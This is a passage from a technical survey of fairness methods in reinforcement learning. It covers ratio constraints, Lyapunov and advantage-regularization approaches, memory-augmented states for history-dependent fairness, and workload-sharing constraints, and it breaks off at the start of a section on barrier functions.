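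Now compare two groups. If A's rate may exceed B's by at most $\delta$, multiplying out the denominators gives

$$\frac{N_A}{D_A} - \frac{N_B}{D_B} \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N_A D_B - N_B D_A \le \delta\, D_A D_B.$$

Every term is now a product of two expected totals, and no cost assigned to single steps adds up to such a product.

Equality between two ratios of expected totals cannot be rearranged into a CMDP constraint, because a random choice between two policies that satisfy the equality can violate it. Suppose one policy approves 90 of 100 applicants in A and 9 of 10 in B, so both rates are 0.9. Another approves 1 of 10 in A and 10 of 100 in B, so both rates are 0.1. If the bank tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, it expects to approve 45.5 of 55 applicants in A and 9.5 of 55 in B, which are rates of 0.83 and 0.17. This cannot happen with a CMDP constraint,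 because the expected cost of a random choice between two policies is the average of their expected costs, which is within budget if both of theirs are.

In small, known problems, the designer can partly get round this by fixing a common rate $c$ in advance. Then $N_A - cD_A = 0$ and $N_B - cD_B = 0$ are ordinary constraints, and the designer can solve the linear programme for many values of $c$ and keep the most profitable result.

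Large problems need a learning algorithm, and most such algorithms rely on the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so an algorithm can judge an action without going back over the whole history. The equation holds because total reward is a sum over steps. The gap between two ratios has no Bellman equation because it isn't such a sum. The effect of one more approval depends on how many people apply over the entire run.

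Xu and colleagues get round this with the quotient rule from calculus. A learning algorithm doesn't need the value of the gap at each state, only the direction in which to change the policy. For one group that direction is

$$\nabla\frac{N}{D} = \frac{\nabla N}{D} - \frac{N\,\nabla D}{D^2}.$$

Here $\nabla N$ and $\nabla D$ are the directions that increase the two totals. Both totals are ordinary sums with their own Bellman equations, so standard methods can estimate each direction separately. The algorithm then combines the directions, using the current totals as weights. Group A in the table has 91 loans and 102 applications, so one more approval raises the rate by 1/102, or about 0.0098, and one more application lowers it by about 91/102², or 0.0087. An additional applicant who gets a loan therefore raises the rate by about 0.001, which matches the change from 91/102 to 92/103.

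Xu and colleagues state the problem as a constraint, with a threshold on the gap. Their algorithm instead maximises the bank's reward minus $\alpha$ times the square of the gap. Because this is a penalty with a fixed weight, it does not guarantee that the gap stays below any particular level.

In the lending simulation, the method reduced the gap in equal opportunity to 0.02, 87.5 per cent lower than the gap left by an algorithm optimized only for profit. The gap was more than 75 per cent lower than with two other fairness methods, one of which discourages actions that widen the gap at the next step. The bank's reward remained high. In a second simulation, about vaccinating people in a social network, the method matched the reward of the algorithm that did not account for fairness and left a gap of 0.01.

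Xu and colleagues point out that the measure constrains the ratio but not the demand, meaning the number of people who would repay. Suppose that 100 people in a group would repay and 50 of them get loans, a rate of 0.5. If 20 of those refused fall into difficulty and no longer qualify, the rate rises to 50 of 80, or 0.625, with no extra loans. They show that their method still works when the designer adds terms to the objective that keep demand from growing or shrinking too far.

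The low gap in lending also depended on information that banks do not have, because the simulator records whether refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, tested what happens when the algorithm has repayment data only for people who got loans. Everyone in that data was approved, so the approval rate among repayers is 100 per cent in both groups and the measured equal-opportunity gap is always zero, whatever the true gap. In their lending simulation, ELBERT's algorithm left a true gap of 0.30, not far below the 0.38 of an algorithm that ignored fairness.

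Valdrighi and colleagues train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and use the predictions to fill in the missing data. Errors in the predictions can also make lending look fair by hiding a real gap, so the method reserves half of the permitted gap for a bound on the error that the predictions might add. The other half is for the gap that the algorithm measures. To keep the bound small, the bank has to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, to see whether people like them repay.

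This reduced the true gap to 0.03, within the limit of 0.05, but the bank made much less money. It started with 1,000 and ended with about 1,246, compared with 1,630 with ELBERT's algorithm. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the two groups equally qualified, none of the methods tested, including this one, got the gap below 0.12. The groups' qualifications depended mostly on where they started and on changes that the admissions policy could hardly influence.

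## Allocating attention among sites: Lyapunov methods

The Lagrangian method limits a policy's total cost over a whole run, and the policy often meets that limit only once training is over. A Lyapunov function replaces the limit on the total with a condition that an algorithm can check in each state. Kushwaha and Biron define a Lyapunov function in control theory as one that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to CMDPs. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) then applied a much weaker version to fairness, in simulations that include a monitor dividing its attention among sites.

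### A budget that holds in every state

Chow and colleagues look for a function $L$ that gives each state an allowance for future cost. The allowance is never negative, and in the starting state $s_0$ it is at most the budget $d$. In every state $s$ the policy must also satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s,a) + \gamma L(s')\big] \le L(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expected cost now, plus the discounted allowance expected in the next state, must fit within the present allowance. (The 2018 paper has no discount and assumes that every run ends, but the argument is the same.)

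Any policy that obeys this local condition everywhere also meets the global budget. The condition holds in $s_0$, and it holds again in $s_1$, so $L(s_1)$ can give way to the cost in $s_1$ plus the discounted allowance in $s_2$:

$$L(s_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[c_0] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s_1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[c_0] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c_1] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[L(s_2)] \;\ge\; \dots$$

After $n$ substitutions, the right-hand side contains the first $n$ discounted costs and a leftover allowance. The leftover is never negative, so the costs cannot add up to more than $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d$.

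Suppose a monitor has a single site. At each step it either watches the site and misses nothing, or leaves it and misses one incident. The expected discounted number of missed incidents has a budget of 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. There is only one state, so $L$ is a single number, 5. If the monitor leaves the site with probability $p$, the condition is $p + 0.9 \times 5 \le 5$, so $p$ can be at most 0.5. At $p = 0.5$, the expected discounted total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5, which equals the budget.

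Finding $L$ is the hard part when there are many states. Chow and colleagues start with a policy that already meets the budget and calculate its expected future cost from each state. Using that cost as $L$ would rule out any policy with a higher cost, so they add part of the unused budget to each step. In the example, the starting policy could be to watch the site all the time, which uses none of the 5 units. Spreading those units evenly over the discounted run gives 0.5 per step, which is why the monitor may leave the site half the time.

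The algorithm then improves the policy within the limits set by $L$, makes the result its new starting policy, and computes $L$ again. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the budget and that none performs worse than the one before. They do not prove that the sequence reaches the best policy, because $L$ may exclude that policy if the starting policy is too different from it. The proofs require known transition probabilities and a first policy that meets the budget.

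They tested the method on a grid of 625 squares, where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination while crossing obstacles no more than five times on average. The Lyapunov method that improves policies in this way kept to this budget however many obstacles there were, and performed well. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget as the obstacles became denser. More cautious methods, including one that gives each step an equal share of the budget, hardly improved on the starting policy.

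### When a neural network estimates the function

In larger problems a neural network has to estimate $L$, so the condition holds only approximately. If the left-hand side can exceed $L(s)$ by an error $e$ in every state, each substitution in the proof adds another error, and the total cost can exceed the budget by $e/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.05, the excess can reach 5, so the total cost could be 10 on a budget of 5. The error may also be much larger in states that the system has rarely visited. Chow and colleagues say that one of their neural versions keeps the policy safe during training if the approximation errors are low. In the grid experiments, both neural versions stayed within the budget once they had found a policy that met it.

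A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many states, so an algorithm cannot impose the condition in each one. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) give one method that replaces the separate conditions with their average over sampled states. A policy can then violate the condition in some states if it has slack in others, which the local condition was meant to prevent. They tested their methods on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal with a limit on the total energy of its collisions. With their methods, the robot reached the goal within the limit more often than with the Lagrangian method, but every algorithm finished training with average collision energy above the limit. They attribute the excess to approximation error and randomness, and partly to a limit that was too strict.

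Averaging the conditions makes the method nearly the same as constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. CPO relies on the advantage of an action, which measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V(s)$ is the expected total if it follows the policy from state $s$ onward. If watching a certain site has an expected total of 12 and the policy's average from that state is 10, the advantage is 2. Learning algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

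CPO computes a second advantage for the cost. At each update it looks for a policy close to the old one that has the highest average reward advantage, and uses the cost advantage to predict whether that policy will stay within the budget. The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting excess over the budget is at most

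$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. CPO did enforce its constraints on simulated robots, but that is an experimental result and the bound does little to explain it.

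### Six units of attention

In the monitoring problem that Yu and colleagues study, a monitor divides six units of attention among five or ten sites at each step. The number of incidents at a site is random, with an average that changes over time. The monitor finds at most one incident per unit, so if it assigns two units to a site with five incidents, it finds two and misses three. Each unit also lowers the site's average by 0.1 for the next step, while the average at a site with no attention rises by 0.1. The monitor earns reward for incidents it finds and loses reward for those it misses.

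The norm is that the monitor should find a similar share of incidents at every site. Yu and colleagues measure the disparity as

$$\Delta = \max_{k,k'} \left| \frac{F_k}{Y_k + 1} - \frac{F_{k'}}{Y_{k'} + 1} \right|,$$

where $F_k$ is the number of incidents found at site $k$ since the start and $Y_k$ is the number that occurred. Suppose there are two sites. At the first, the monitor has found 30 of 39 incidents, a ratio of 30/40 or 0.75. At the second it has found 11 of 19, a ratio of 11/20 or 0.55, so $\Delta$ is 0.20. At the next step nothing happens at the first site, while the second has five incidents and the monitor finds two. The second ratio falls to 13/25, or 0.52, and $\Delta$ rises to 0.23.

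Yu and colleagues train the monitor with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy by its advantages and limits the size of each change. They replace the advantage with

$$\beta_0 A + \beta_1 \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}),$$

where $\omega$ is the disparity they tolerate and the last term applies only when $\Delta_t$ is above $\omega$. The first added term penalises a disparity above the threshold, and the second penalises a further rise. With a threshold of 0.05, the step from 0.20 to 0.23 gives 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 for the first and 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03 for the second.

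The larger of these penalties has little influence on what the monitor learns. It depends on the disparity before the monitor acts, so it is the same for every available action. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so a policy cannot make all of them less likely, and an equal penalty on all of them cancels out on average. PPO's limit on the size of policy changes makes the cancellation inexact. Valdrighi and colleagues reuse this penalty in their lending method, but base it on the next step's disparity when the present action cannot affect the current disparity.

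The second penalty does distinguish between actions. Its weight in the monitoring experiments was 0.63, so an action that widens the gap by 0.03 loses about 0.019 compared with one that leaves the gap unchanged. The ordinary advantage had a weight of 0.05, so the action that widens the gap still scores higher if its ordinary advantage is larger by more than about 0.38.

### Results in three simulations

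Yu and colleagues compared their method with CPO, PPO without a fairness term, and PPO with a fairness penalty in the reward. They also compared it with rules written by people. In the monitoring problem, a greedy rule assigned each unit to the site where it was most likely to find an incident.

With five sites, all the PPO methods earned more reward than the greedy rule. The new method did about as well as the method that adds a penalty to the reward. Both kept the disparity low more consistently than the greedy rule did, although the greedy rule was the fairest at the end of the run. CPO earned little because it drove the incident rates to zero early. The reward counts incidents found, so a monitor that prevents every incident earns nothing, even though most people would call that a success.

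With ten sites, the monitor cannot watch them all at once. The new method clearly outperformed PPO with a penalty in the reward, and it roughly matched CPO in both reward and fairness while training two to three times faster. The greedy rule performed very poorly. Yu and colleagues observe that it tends to focus on one site at a time, which fails because placing six units at one site lowers its rate by 0.6 while the rates at the other nine rise by 0.9 in total. Placing one unit at each of six sites also lowers rates by 0.6 in total, but the rates at the remaining four rise by only 0.4 in total. The greedy rule still had a lower disparity than PPO with or without the penalty. A monitor that misses most incidents at every site can score well on $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ compares only the shares of incidents found.

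The second experiment used the lending simulation with seven credit scores and equal opportunity as the norm. A rule that maximised profit subject to equal opportunity at every step was the fairest, but it had access to the true repayment probabilities and the distribution of scores. The new method lacked that information but made more profit than this rule and was competitive on fairness. CPO was also among the fairest but made no profit.

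Like ELBERT, the new method requires data on which refused applicants would have repaid. Without these data, it left a disparity of 0.37 in Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, hardly better than ordinary PPO. With them, the disparity was 0.05, and the bank's final funds fell from about 1,627 to 1,157. Their timings confirm that training the method takes little computation, at 7.75 minutes compared with 7.34 for ordinary PPO and 10.68 for another constrained algorithm.

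The third experiment simulated a disease spreading through the social network of a karate club. At each step the algorithm could vaccinate one person, and the norm was that the ratio of vaccinations to new infections should be equal in the network's two communities. The new method was no fairer than adding a penalty to the reward, and it earned slightly less reward. CPO was again among the fairest methods but earned the least reward.

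The three results don't establish that putting the penalty in the advantage function generally works better than putting it in the reward. The clearest gain came in one setting, with ten sites, and each method's performance depends on weights that Yu and colleagues tuned. The reward penalty's weight was 10 in the monitoring problem, 2 in lending and 0.1 in vaccination.

### Why no Lyapunov guarantee follows

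Yu and colleagues present the two added terms as a use of Lyapunov methods, with $\Delta$ as the quantity that should fall. They accurately describe the second term as a "soft requirement". Both terms only discourage some actions, and a large enough reward can outweigh them, whereas Chow and colleagues' condition excludes any policy that breaks it. No policy could keep $\Delta$ from ever rising, because incidents are random and a burst at one site can widen the gap wherever the monitor looks. A guarantee would have to concern the expected change in $\Delta$, and Yu and colleagues do not prove one.

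They argue that their method avoids reward engineering, in which the designer has to justify a weight for fairness against the main goal. But the method has three weights of its own, which differ between experiments: 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for monitoring, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for lending, and 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 for vaccination. Moving a penalty from the reward to the advantage also limits how far ahead it accounts for effects. A penalty in the reward counts toward the expected total, so the algorithm can learn that an action will widen the gap ten steps later. The terms added to the advantage compare only the present step with the next one. Xu and colleagues' ELBERT method also modifies the advantage, but avoids this problem because it follows the gradient of a long-run measure.

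A Lyapunov function must also be a function of the state, but $\Delta$ depends on running totals. The policy observes an applicant's credit score and group in the lending experiment and everyone's health in the vaccination experiment, but it doesn't observe the totals in either. Approving an applicant from group B with a middling score could narrow the gap if the bank has so far approved a smaller share of B's good borrowers than of A's, or widen it if the bank has approved a larger share. The policy observes the same state in both cases, so it must approve with the same probability. State augmentation would solve this by adding the totals to its observations.

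Running totals also weaken the penalty as a run goes on. Missing one more incident lowers the ratio by 0.026 when the monitor has found 11 of 19 at a site, but by less than 0.0003 when it has found 1,100 of 1,999. A late failure therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, although it matters just as much to the people at the site.

Yu and colleagues warn that their method optimises only for the definitions it is given. The best way to reduce the measured disparity may not be the most socially acceptable one, and it may produce behaviour that is unfair by another standard.

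### Equal decisions and equal conditions

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method by another standard. They distinguish short-term fairness, which concerns the decisions made over a recent period, from long-term fairness, which concerns the conditions people end up in. Lending is fair in the long term if the two groups come to have the same distribution of credit scores. They measure the distance between the distributions as the smallest average number of points that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

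Hu and colleagues re-ran Yu and colleagues' method in versions of the same three simulations. In lending, the method kept the short-term gap below 0.1, but the distance between the groups' credit scores grew over time and was the largest of any method they tested. In monitoring, it had the best short-term fairness, which they defined as equal attention to every site, but was among the worst in long-term fairness and in reward. In the vaccination problem, it was again the fairest in the short term but had the lowest reward.

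The two aims conflict in the monitoring simulation. Suppose one site averages three incidents per step and another averages one. Each unit of attention lowers a site's rate by the same amount, so equal attention leaves a difference of two. To equalize the rates, the monitor has to give the first site more attention, which violates short-term fairness as Hu and colleagues define it.

Their own algorithm handles the two aims separately. For short-term fairness, it replaces an action with a fairer one if the policy gives the two nearly equal probabilities. For example, if a bank's policy would approve an applicant with probability 0.52 and refuse with probability 0.48, the algorithm can switch the decision with little loss of profit. For long-term fairness, it lowers the advantage if the distance between the groups grows while short-term fairness is poor, and raises it if the distance shrinks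 while short-term fairness is acceptable. Otherwise, it leaves the advantage unchanged.

This algorithm had the best long-term fairness in all three simulations. In lending, it also kept the short-term gap below 0.1 and earned a similar profit to the other methods. The comparison favours it somewhat, since Hu and colleagues designed it to improve the measure they used, while Yu and colleagues' method had a different target. Hu and colleagues' algorithm also relies on a tuned weight, so it offers no guarantee either.

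Hu and colleagues argue that long-term fairness eventually makes short-term fairness easier. If the groups' score distributions are close, any decision rule that changes gradually with the score must treat the groups almost alike. For example, if the chance of approval changes by at most 0.1 per point of credit score and the distributions are half a point apart, the approval rates can differ by at most 0.05. The argument does not cover a rule with a sharp cut-off, where one point can turn a refusal into an approval.

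Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, use a norm that requires the expected total gain in people's qualifications over a run to be equal for both groups. Gains add up over time, so the total has a Bellman equation and the algorithm can account for effects many steps ahead, although it still enforces the norm with a weighted penalty. They split the difference in gains between groups into a direct effect of decisions, a delayed effect through later states, and a remainder from the environment. From this they argue that long-term fairness need not conflict with one short-term norm, benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a favourable decision are equally likely to receive it. However, equal gains do not close an existing gap. If one group starts with an average score of 600 and the other with 500, and both gain 50 points, the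 policy satisfies Lear and Zhang's norm while the groups remain 100 points apart.

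## Dividing goods over time: fairness that depends on the past

The simulated bank in the last section had no access to the running totals by which its fairness was judged. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, study this problem in its simplest form, where a decision maker hands out goods over time and the fairness of the next choice depends on who has already received what. In one example, 80,000 doses of vaccine are delivered to countries A and B over four months. Sending 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B gives each country 40,000, but B waits two months for its first dose. Sending each country 10,000 a month gives the same totals without that wait. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as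 an input.

### One situation, two histories

Suppose a baker gives six doughnuts to three children, A, B and C, one per round, and each child should end up with two. The last doughnut should go to C if the counts after five rounds are (2, 2, 1), but to B if they are (2, 1, 2). If the state records only that there is one doughnut and three children, the policy has to treat both cases alike. The best it can do is choose a child at random each round, which gives every child two doughnuts with probability 90/729, or about 12 per cent.

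Adding the round number to the state would allow a fixed rota, but this would be fair only if everyone always turned up. In Alamdari and colleagues' version, each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to someone absent is wasted, so a rota with no record of who missed a turn soon becomes unfair.

### When to judge fairness

Alamdari and colleagues write $U(\tau_t)$ for how well each person has done after $t$ steps of a history $\tau$, for example the number of doughnuts each has received. A function $W$ turns these numbers into a fairness score. They define four kinds of fairness by when the decision maker's record is assessed:

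- Long-term fairness is the score at the end of the run, $W(U(\tau_T))$.
- Periodic fairness combines the assessments after every $p$ steps, at $\tau_p, \tau_{2p}$ and so on.
- Anytime fairness is periodic fairness with $p = 1$.
- Bounded fairness combines the assessments at moments picked out by some condition, such as each time another dozen doughnuts has been handed out.

These are scores to maximise, but a threshold turns them into constraints. Suppose the largest and smallest counts may differ by at most 1 at every assessment. The table gives the difference after each round for three orders of serving:

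| Order | Difference after rounds 1 to 6 | Long-term | Every 2 rounds | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B C C | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| A B A C C B | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| A B C A B C | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | passes | passes | passes |

When the state includes the counts, anytime fairness with this threshold constrains every state. Long-term fairness constrains only the last state, and periodic fairness constrains every $p$-th state. A bounded constraint applies only in states that meet its condition, and the decision maker may be able to influence when it applies. If assessments start only once every child has had a doughnut, the order A A B B C C passes, because the baker delays the first assessment by making C wait.

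Anytime fairness is weaker if the assessments are averaged, since a good month can then make up for a bad one. Alamdari and colleagues also consider taking the minimum, so that only the worst moment counts. Neither method shows who was behind at each moment, so they propose adding up, over all rounds, each person's count minus the average count. In the order A B C A B C, the totals are +2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C, because A is always served before C. Reversing the second half, to A B C C B A, brings all three totals to zero.

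They score each history a policy can produce and then average the scores. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for first averaging what each person receives across histories and then scoring those averages. The two methods can give very different results. If the baker draws lots and gives all six doughnuts to the winner, each child gets two on average, so the averages are equal even though every history is as unequal as possible. Whether that is fair depends on whether the norm concerns people's chances or what they end up with.

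### Adding counters to the state

State augmentation solves the baker's problem by adding a memory $m$ to the ordinary state $s$. After each step, a fixed rule computes the new memory from the old memory, the action and the new state. Here the rule adds 1 to the count of whoever received the doughnut. Three children at the counter with counts 2, 2, 1 is now a different state from three children at the counter with counts 2, 1, 2, so an ordinary policy can respond correctly to each. For periodic fairness, the memory also needs a clock that resets every $p$ steps. The memory can also record that an agent has broken a legal or moral rule. A shield can enforce periodic fairness at run time by overriding individual decisions.

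The price is a larger state space. With $n$ recipients and $T$ rounds, the number of possible sets of counts is

$$\binom{T+n}{n} = \frac{(T+n)!}{T!\,n!}.$$

For three children and six rounds, this is 84, far fewer than the 1,093 possible sequences of recipients, because the counters don't record order. For five customers and 100 rounds, it is about 97 million. Each set of counts can occur with any of the 32 combinations of customers present, so there are about 3.1 billion states in total. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies that total by about 30.

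A finite memory cannot hold exact totals in a process that never ends. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when $U$ takes finitely many values and a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can recognise the histories that lead to each value.

### What smaller memories lose

A designer can reduce the number of states by capping the counters, but a cap hides differences above it. With a cap of 2, the counts (3, 2, 2) are recorded as (2, 2, 2), so the baker no longer knows that A is ahead. Resetting the counters every month erases any imbalance from earlier months. If every month starts from zero and ends at (2, 1, 0), A is 24 doughnuts ahead of C after a year, although the counters show a gap of only 2 at the end of each month.

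Subtracting the smallest count from all the counts is safer, because it turns (5, 4, 4) into (1, 0, 0) and keeps every difference. If the norm is that counts may never differ by more than 1, this memory needs $2^n - 1$ states, or 7 for three children, however long the process runs. A strict constraint can therefore need less memory than a loose one. But the subtraction loses the totals, and some measures depend on them. Alamdari and colleagues use Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, in the form $\sum_i \log(U_i + 1)$. One more doughnut raises this by 0.69 for a customer who has had none and by 0.01 for a customer who has had 100. If each is the worst-off customer in their shop, the reduced memory stores a zero for both and can't distinguish them.

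Some norms require less information from the start. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) measures unfairness by the variance of people's accumulated utilities at the end of a run. It splits this variance into one part per person, which depends only on that person's total and the average, so the estimate for each person uses two numbers from the record instead of $n$.

The same researchers also propose letting the past fade. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), each person's record is updated by

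$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is what the person has just received and $\gamma_p$ is a discount on the past. If $u_t$ is at most 1, the record can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma_p)$. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$ the limit is 100, whereas an exact total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. The cost is that old inequalities vanish from the record. A lead of 10 units counts as 5 after 69 steps and as 0.01 after 690.

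Kumar and Yeoh think some forgetting is desirable. If Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins, a policy that uses exact totals and favours the worst-off gives Bob everything until he catches up, which Alice could reasonably call unfair. They also cite psychological research showing that people forgive old wrongs more readily. But they accept that exact records suit fields such as health care and education funding, where the aim may be to correct historical disparities. The value of $\gamma_p$ determines how long a past shortfall affects later allocations, so computational convenience is a poor reason for choosing it.

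Their experiments had ten recipients and two resources per step, and two of the recipients usually valued the resources more than the others did. Policies with exact totals kept inequality low in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps they did no better than policies without memory. Policies with a fading record still worked in the longest runs, even when judged by exact totals. However, each policy trained for one million steps, which is only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh observe that some of the weaker policies seemed to be catching up when training stopped, so the result shows that exact totals slow learning, but not that they prevent it.

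### Learning from histories that did not happen

A learning algorithm needs data on many combinations of situation and counts before it can estimate their values well. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, speeds up learning by reusing each real experience with invented counts. It builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value $Q(x,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $x$. After each step, Q-learning moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

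Suppose the counts are (1, 1, 0) and the baker gives a doughnut to C. The new counts are (1, 1, 1), and the reward is $\log(2 \times 2 \times 2) = 2.08$. Who comes to the counter next doesn't depend on the counts, and the algorithm knows both the rule for updating them and the formula for the reward. So it can work out what would have happened from other counts:

| Counts before | Counts after a doughnut for C | Reward |
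|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (real) | 1, 1, 1 | 2.08 |
| 2, 2, 1 (invented) | 2, 2, 2 | 3.30 |
| 2, 2, 2 (invented) | 2, 2, 3 | 3.58 |

The algorithm can validly learn about the value of serving C from each row, even though the baker has handed out only one doughnut. In the doughnut experiments, the algorithm raised each customer's count by 1 or 2 in every combination, which gives 8 invented experiences per step for three customers and 32 for five.

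FairQCM has to choose the invented memories before it observes the outcome of the action. If it invented extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. The version that stores $Q$ in a table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if it takes this precaution, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks its updates at a suitable rate. The method also requires that the record not influence what happens next. If customers who had been passed over stopped coming, FairQCM could learn little from the real experience about what would follow from a different record.

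The main doughnut experiment had five customers and 100 steps per run. Alamdari and colleagues trained each method for 1,000 runs and repeated the training ten times. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than neural networks given exact counters, counters with the smallest count subtracted, or counters reset to zero whenever all were equal. It also beat a recurrent network, which has no explicit counters and learns what to remember. The recurrent network did better than some of the others and was quicker to stop wasting doughnuts. FairQCM also did best in a smaller experiment with three customers, 12 steps and values stored in a table.

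Another experiment simulated a bank with four applicants, two in each group. Applicants in one group started with a 50 per cent chance of repaying and those in the other with 90 per cent, and each loan moved the borrower's chance up or down by 10 percentage points. Over 40 steps, the bank had to keep the number of loans to the two groups as equal as possible at every step while making a profit of at least 10 per cent. The reward measured fairness, and a large penalty at the end of the run enforced the profit requirement. FairQCM was again the fairest method, and all the methods reached the profit target.

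In the main doughnut experiment, FairQCM used the same exact counters as one of its rivals, so its advantage over that rival came from how it learned, not from a better memory. But FairQCM also learned from batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the rival. The comparison shows that FairQCM needs fewer real decisions, which matters most when those decisions affect people, but not that it needs less computation.

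### A threshold on shared work

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, make a history-dependent norm an explicit constraint. Their setting is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together, and the norm is that the agents should share the work. They measure this with Jain's fairness index, which comes from research on computer networks. If agent $i$ has completed $w_i$ tasks so far, the index for $n$ agents is

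$$F(w) = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all the workloads are equal and $1/n$ when one of the $n$ agents does everything. If three agents complete 4, 2 and 2 tasks, the index is $8^2/(3 \times 24) = 0.89$. If they complete 6, 1 and 1, it is $8^2/(3 \times 38) = 0.56$. A minimum of 0.75 therefore allows only the first division of labour.

Ekpo and colleagues first write the constraint as $F(w_t) \ge \tau$ in every state, where $\tau$ is the threshold. They call this intractable and instead require only that the expected discounted sum of $\tau - F(w_t)$ be at most zero, so a high index later can make up for a low one earlier. The strict version would also be impossible to satisfy at the start of a run, because after the first completed task the workloads are (1, 0, 0) and the index is 0.33, whoever did the task. They use the Lagrangian method with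 the multiplier capped at 20.

Such a constraint calls for state augmentation, but Ekpo and colleagues describe the state in their experiments as symbolic and spatial features, and they mention the workload counters separately. Agents that can't observe the counters must use their recurrent networks to keep track of who has done what.

The experiments simulate a resuscitation by three agents with different skills. They have to fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The results are averages over five training runs:

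| Method | Resuscitations completed | Mean index | Runs that met the threshold | Final multiplier or weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0.33 | – | 0 |
| Fixed penalty | 87% | 0.43 | – | 10 |
| Fixed penalty | 90% | 0.47 | – | 30 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Threshold 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% | 7.4 |
| Threshold 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% | 20 |

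Without a fairness term, the index was about as low as it can be with three agents, which suggests that one agent did nearly all the counted work. Sharing the work more evenly did not make the team less successful. With a threshold of 0.85, the index was far higher than with either fixed penalty, and the difference was statistically significant even with only five runs. The multiplier finished at its cap of 20, so the algorithm could not have raised it further if the agents had fallen below the threshold.

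The figures for the middle thresholds are inconsistent. If 99 per cent of runs had an index of at least 0.75, the mean would be at least 0.74, but the reported mean is 0.67. For the threshold of 0.65, the mean is 0.64, although every run supposedly met the threshold. The two columns therefore can't describe the same runs by the same measure, so the near-perfect compliance that Ekpo and colleagues report for these two thresholds is doubtful.

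## Correcting decisions as they are made: barrier functions and fairness shields

Ekpo and colleagues' agents had to meet their fairness threshold only on average, so a high index late in a run could make up for a low one earlier. A barrier function prevents this by imposing a condition at every step. A system that starts in the permitted set and always meets the condition never leaves that set.

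### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is zero or more in the permitted states and negative everywhere else. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the standard version for systems that move continuously, such as robots, where the condition limits how fast $h$ may fall. For systems that move in steps, the condition is a lower bound on the next value of $h$, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains. In its simplest form it is

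$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

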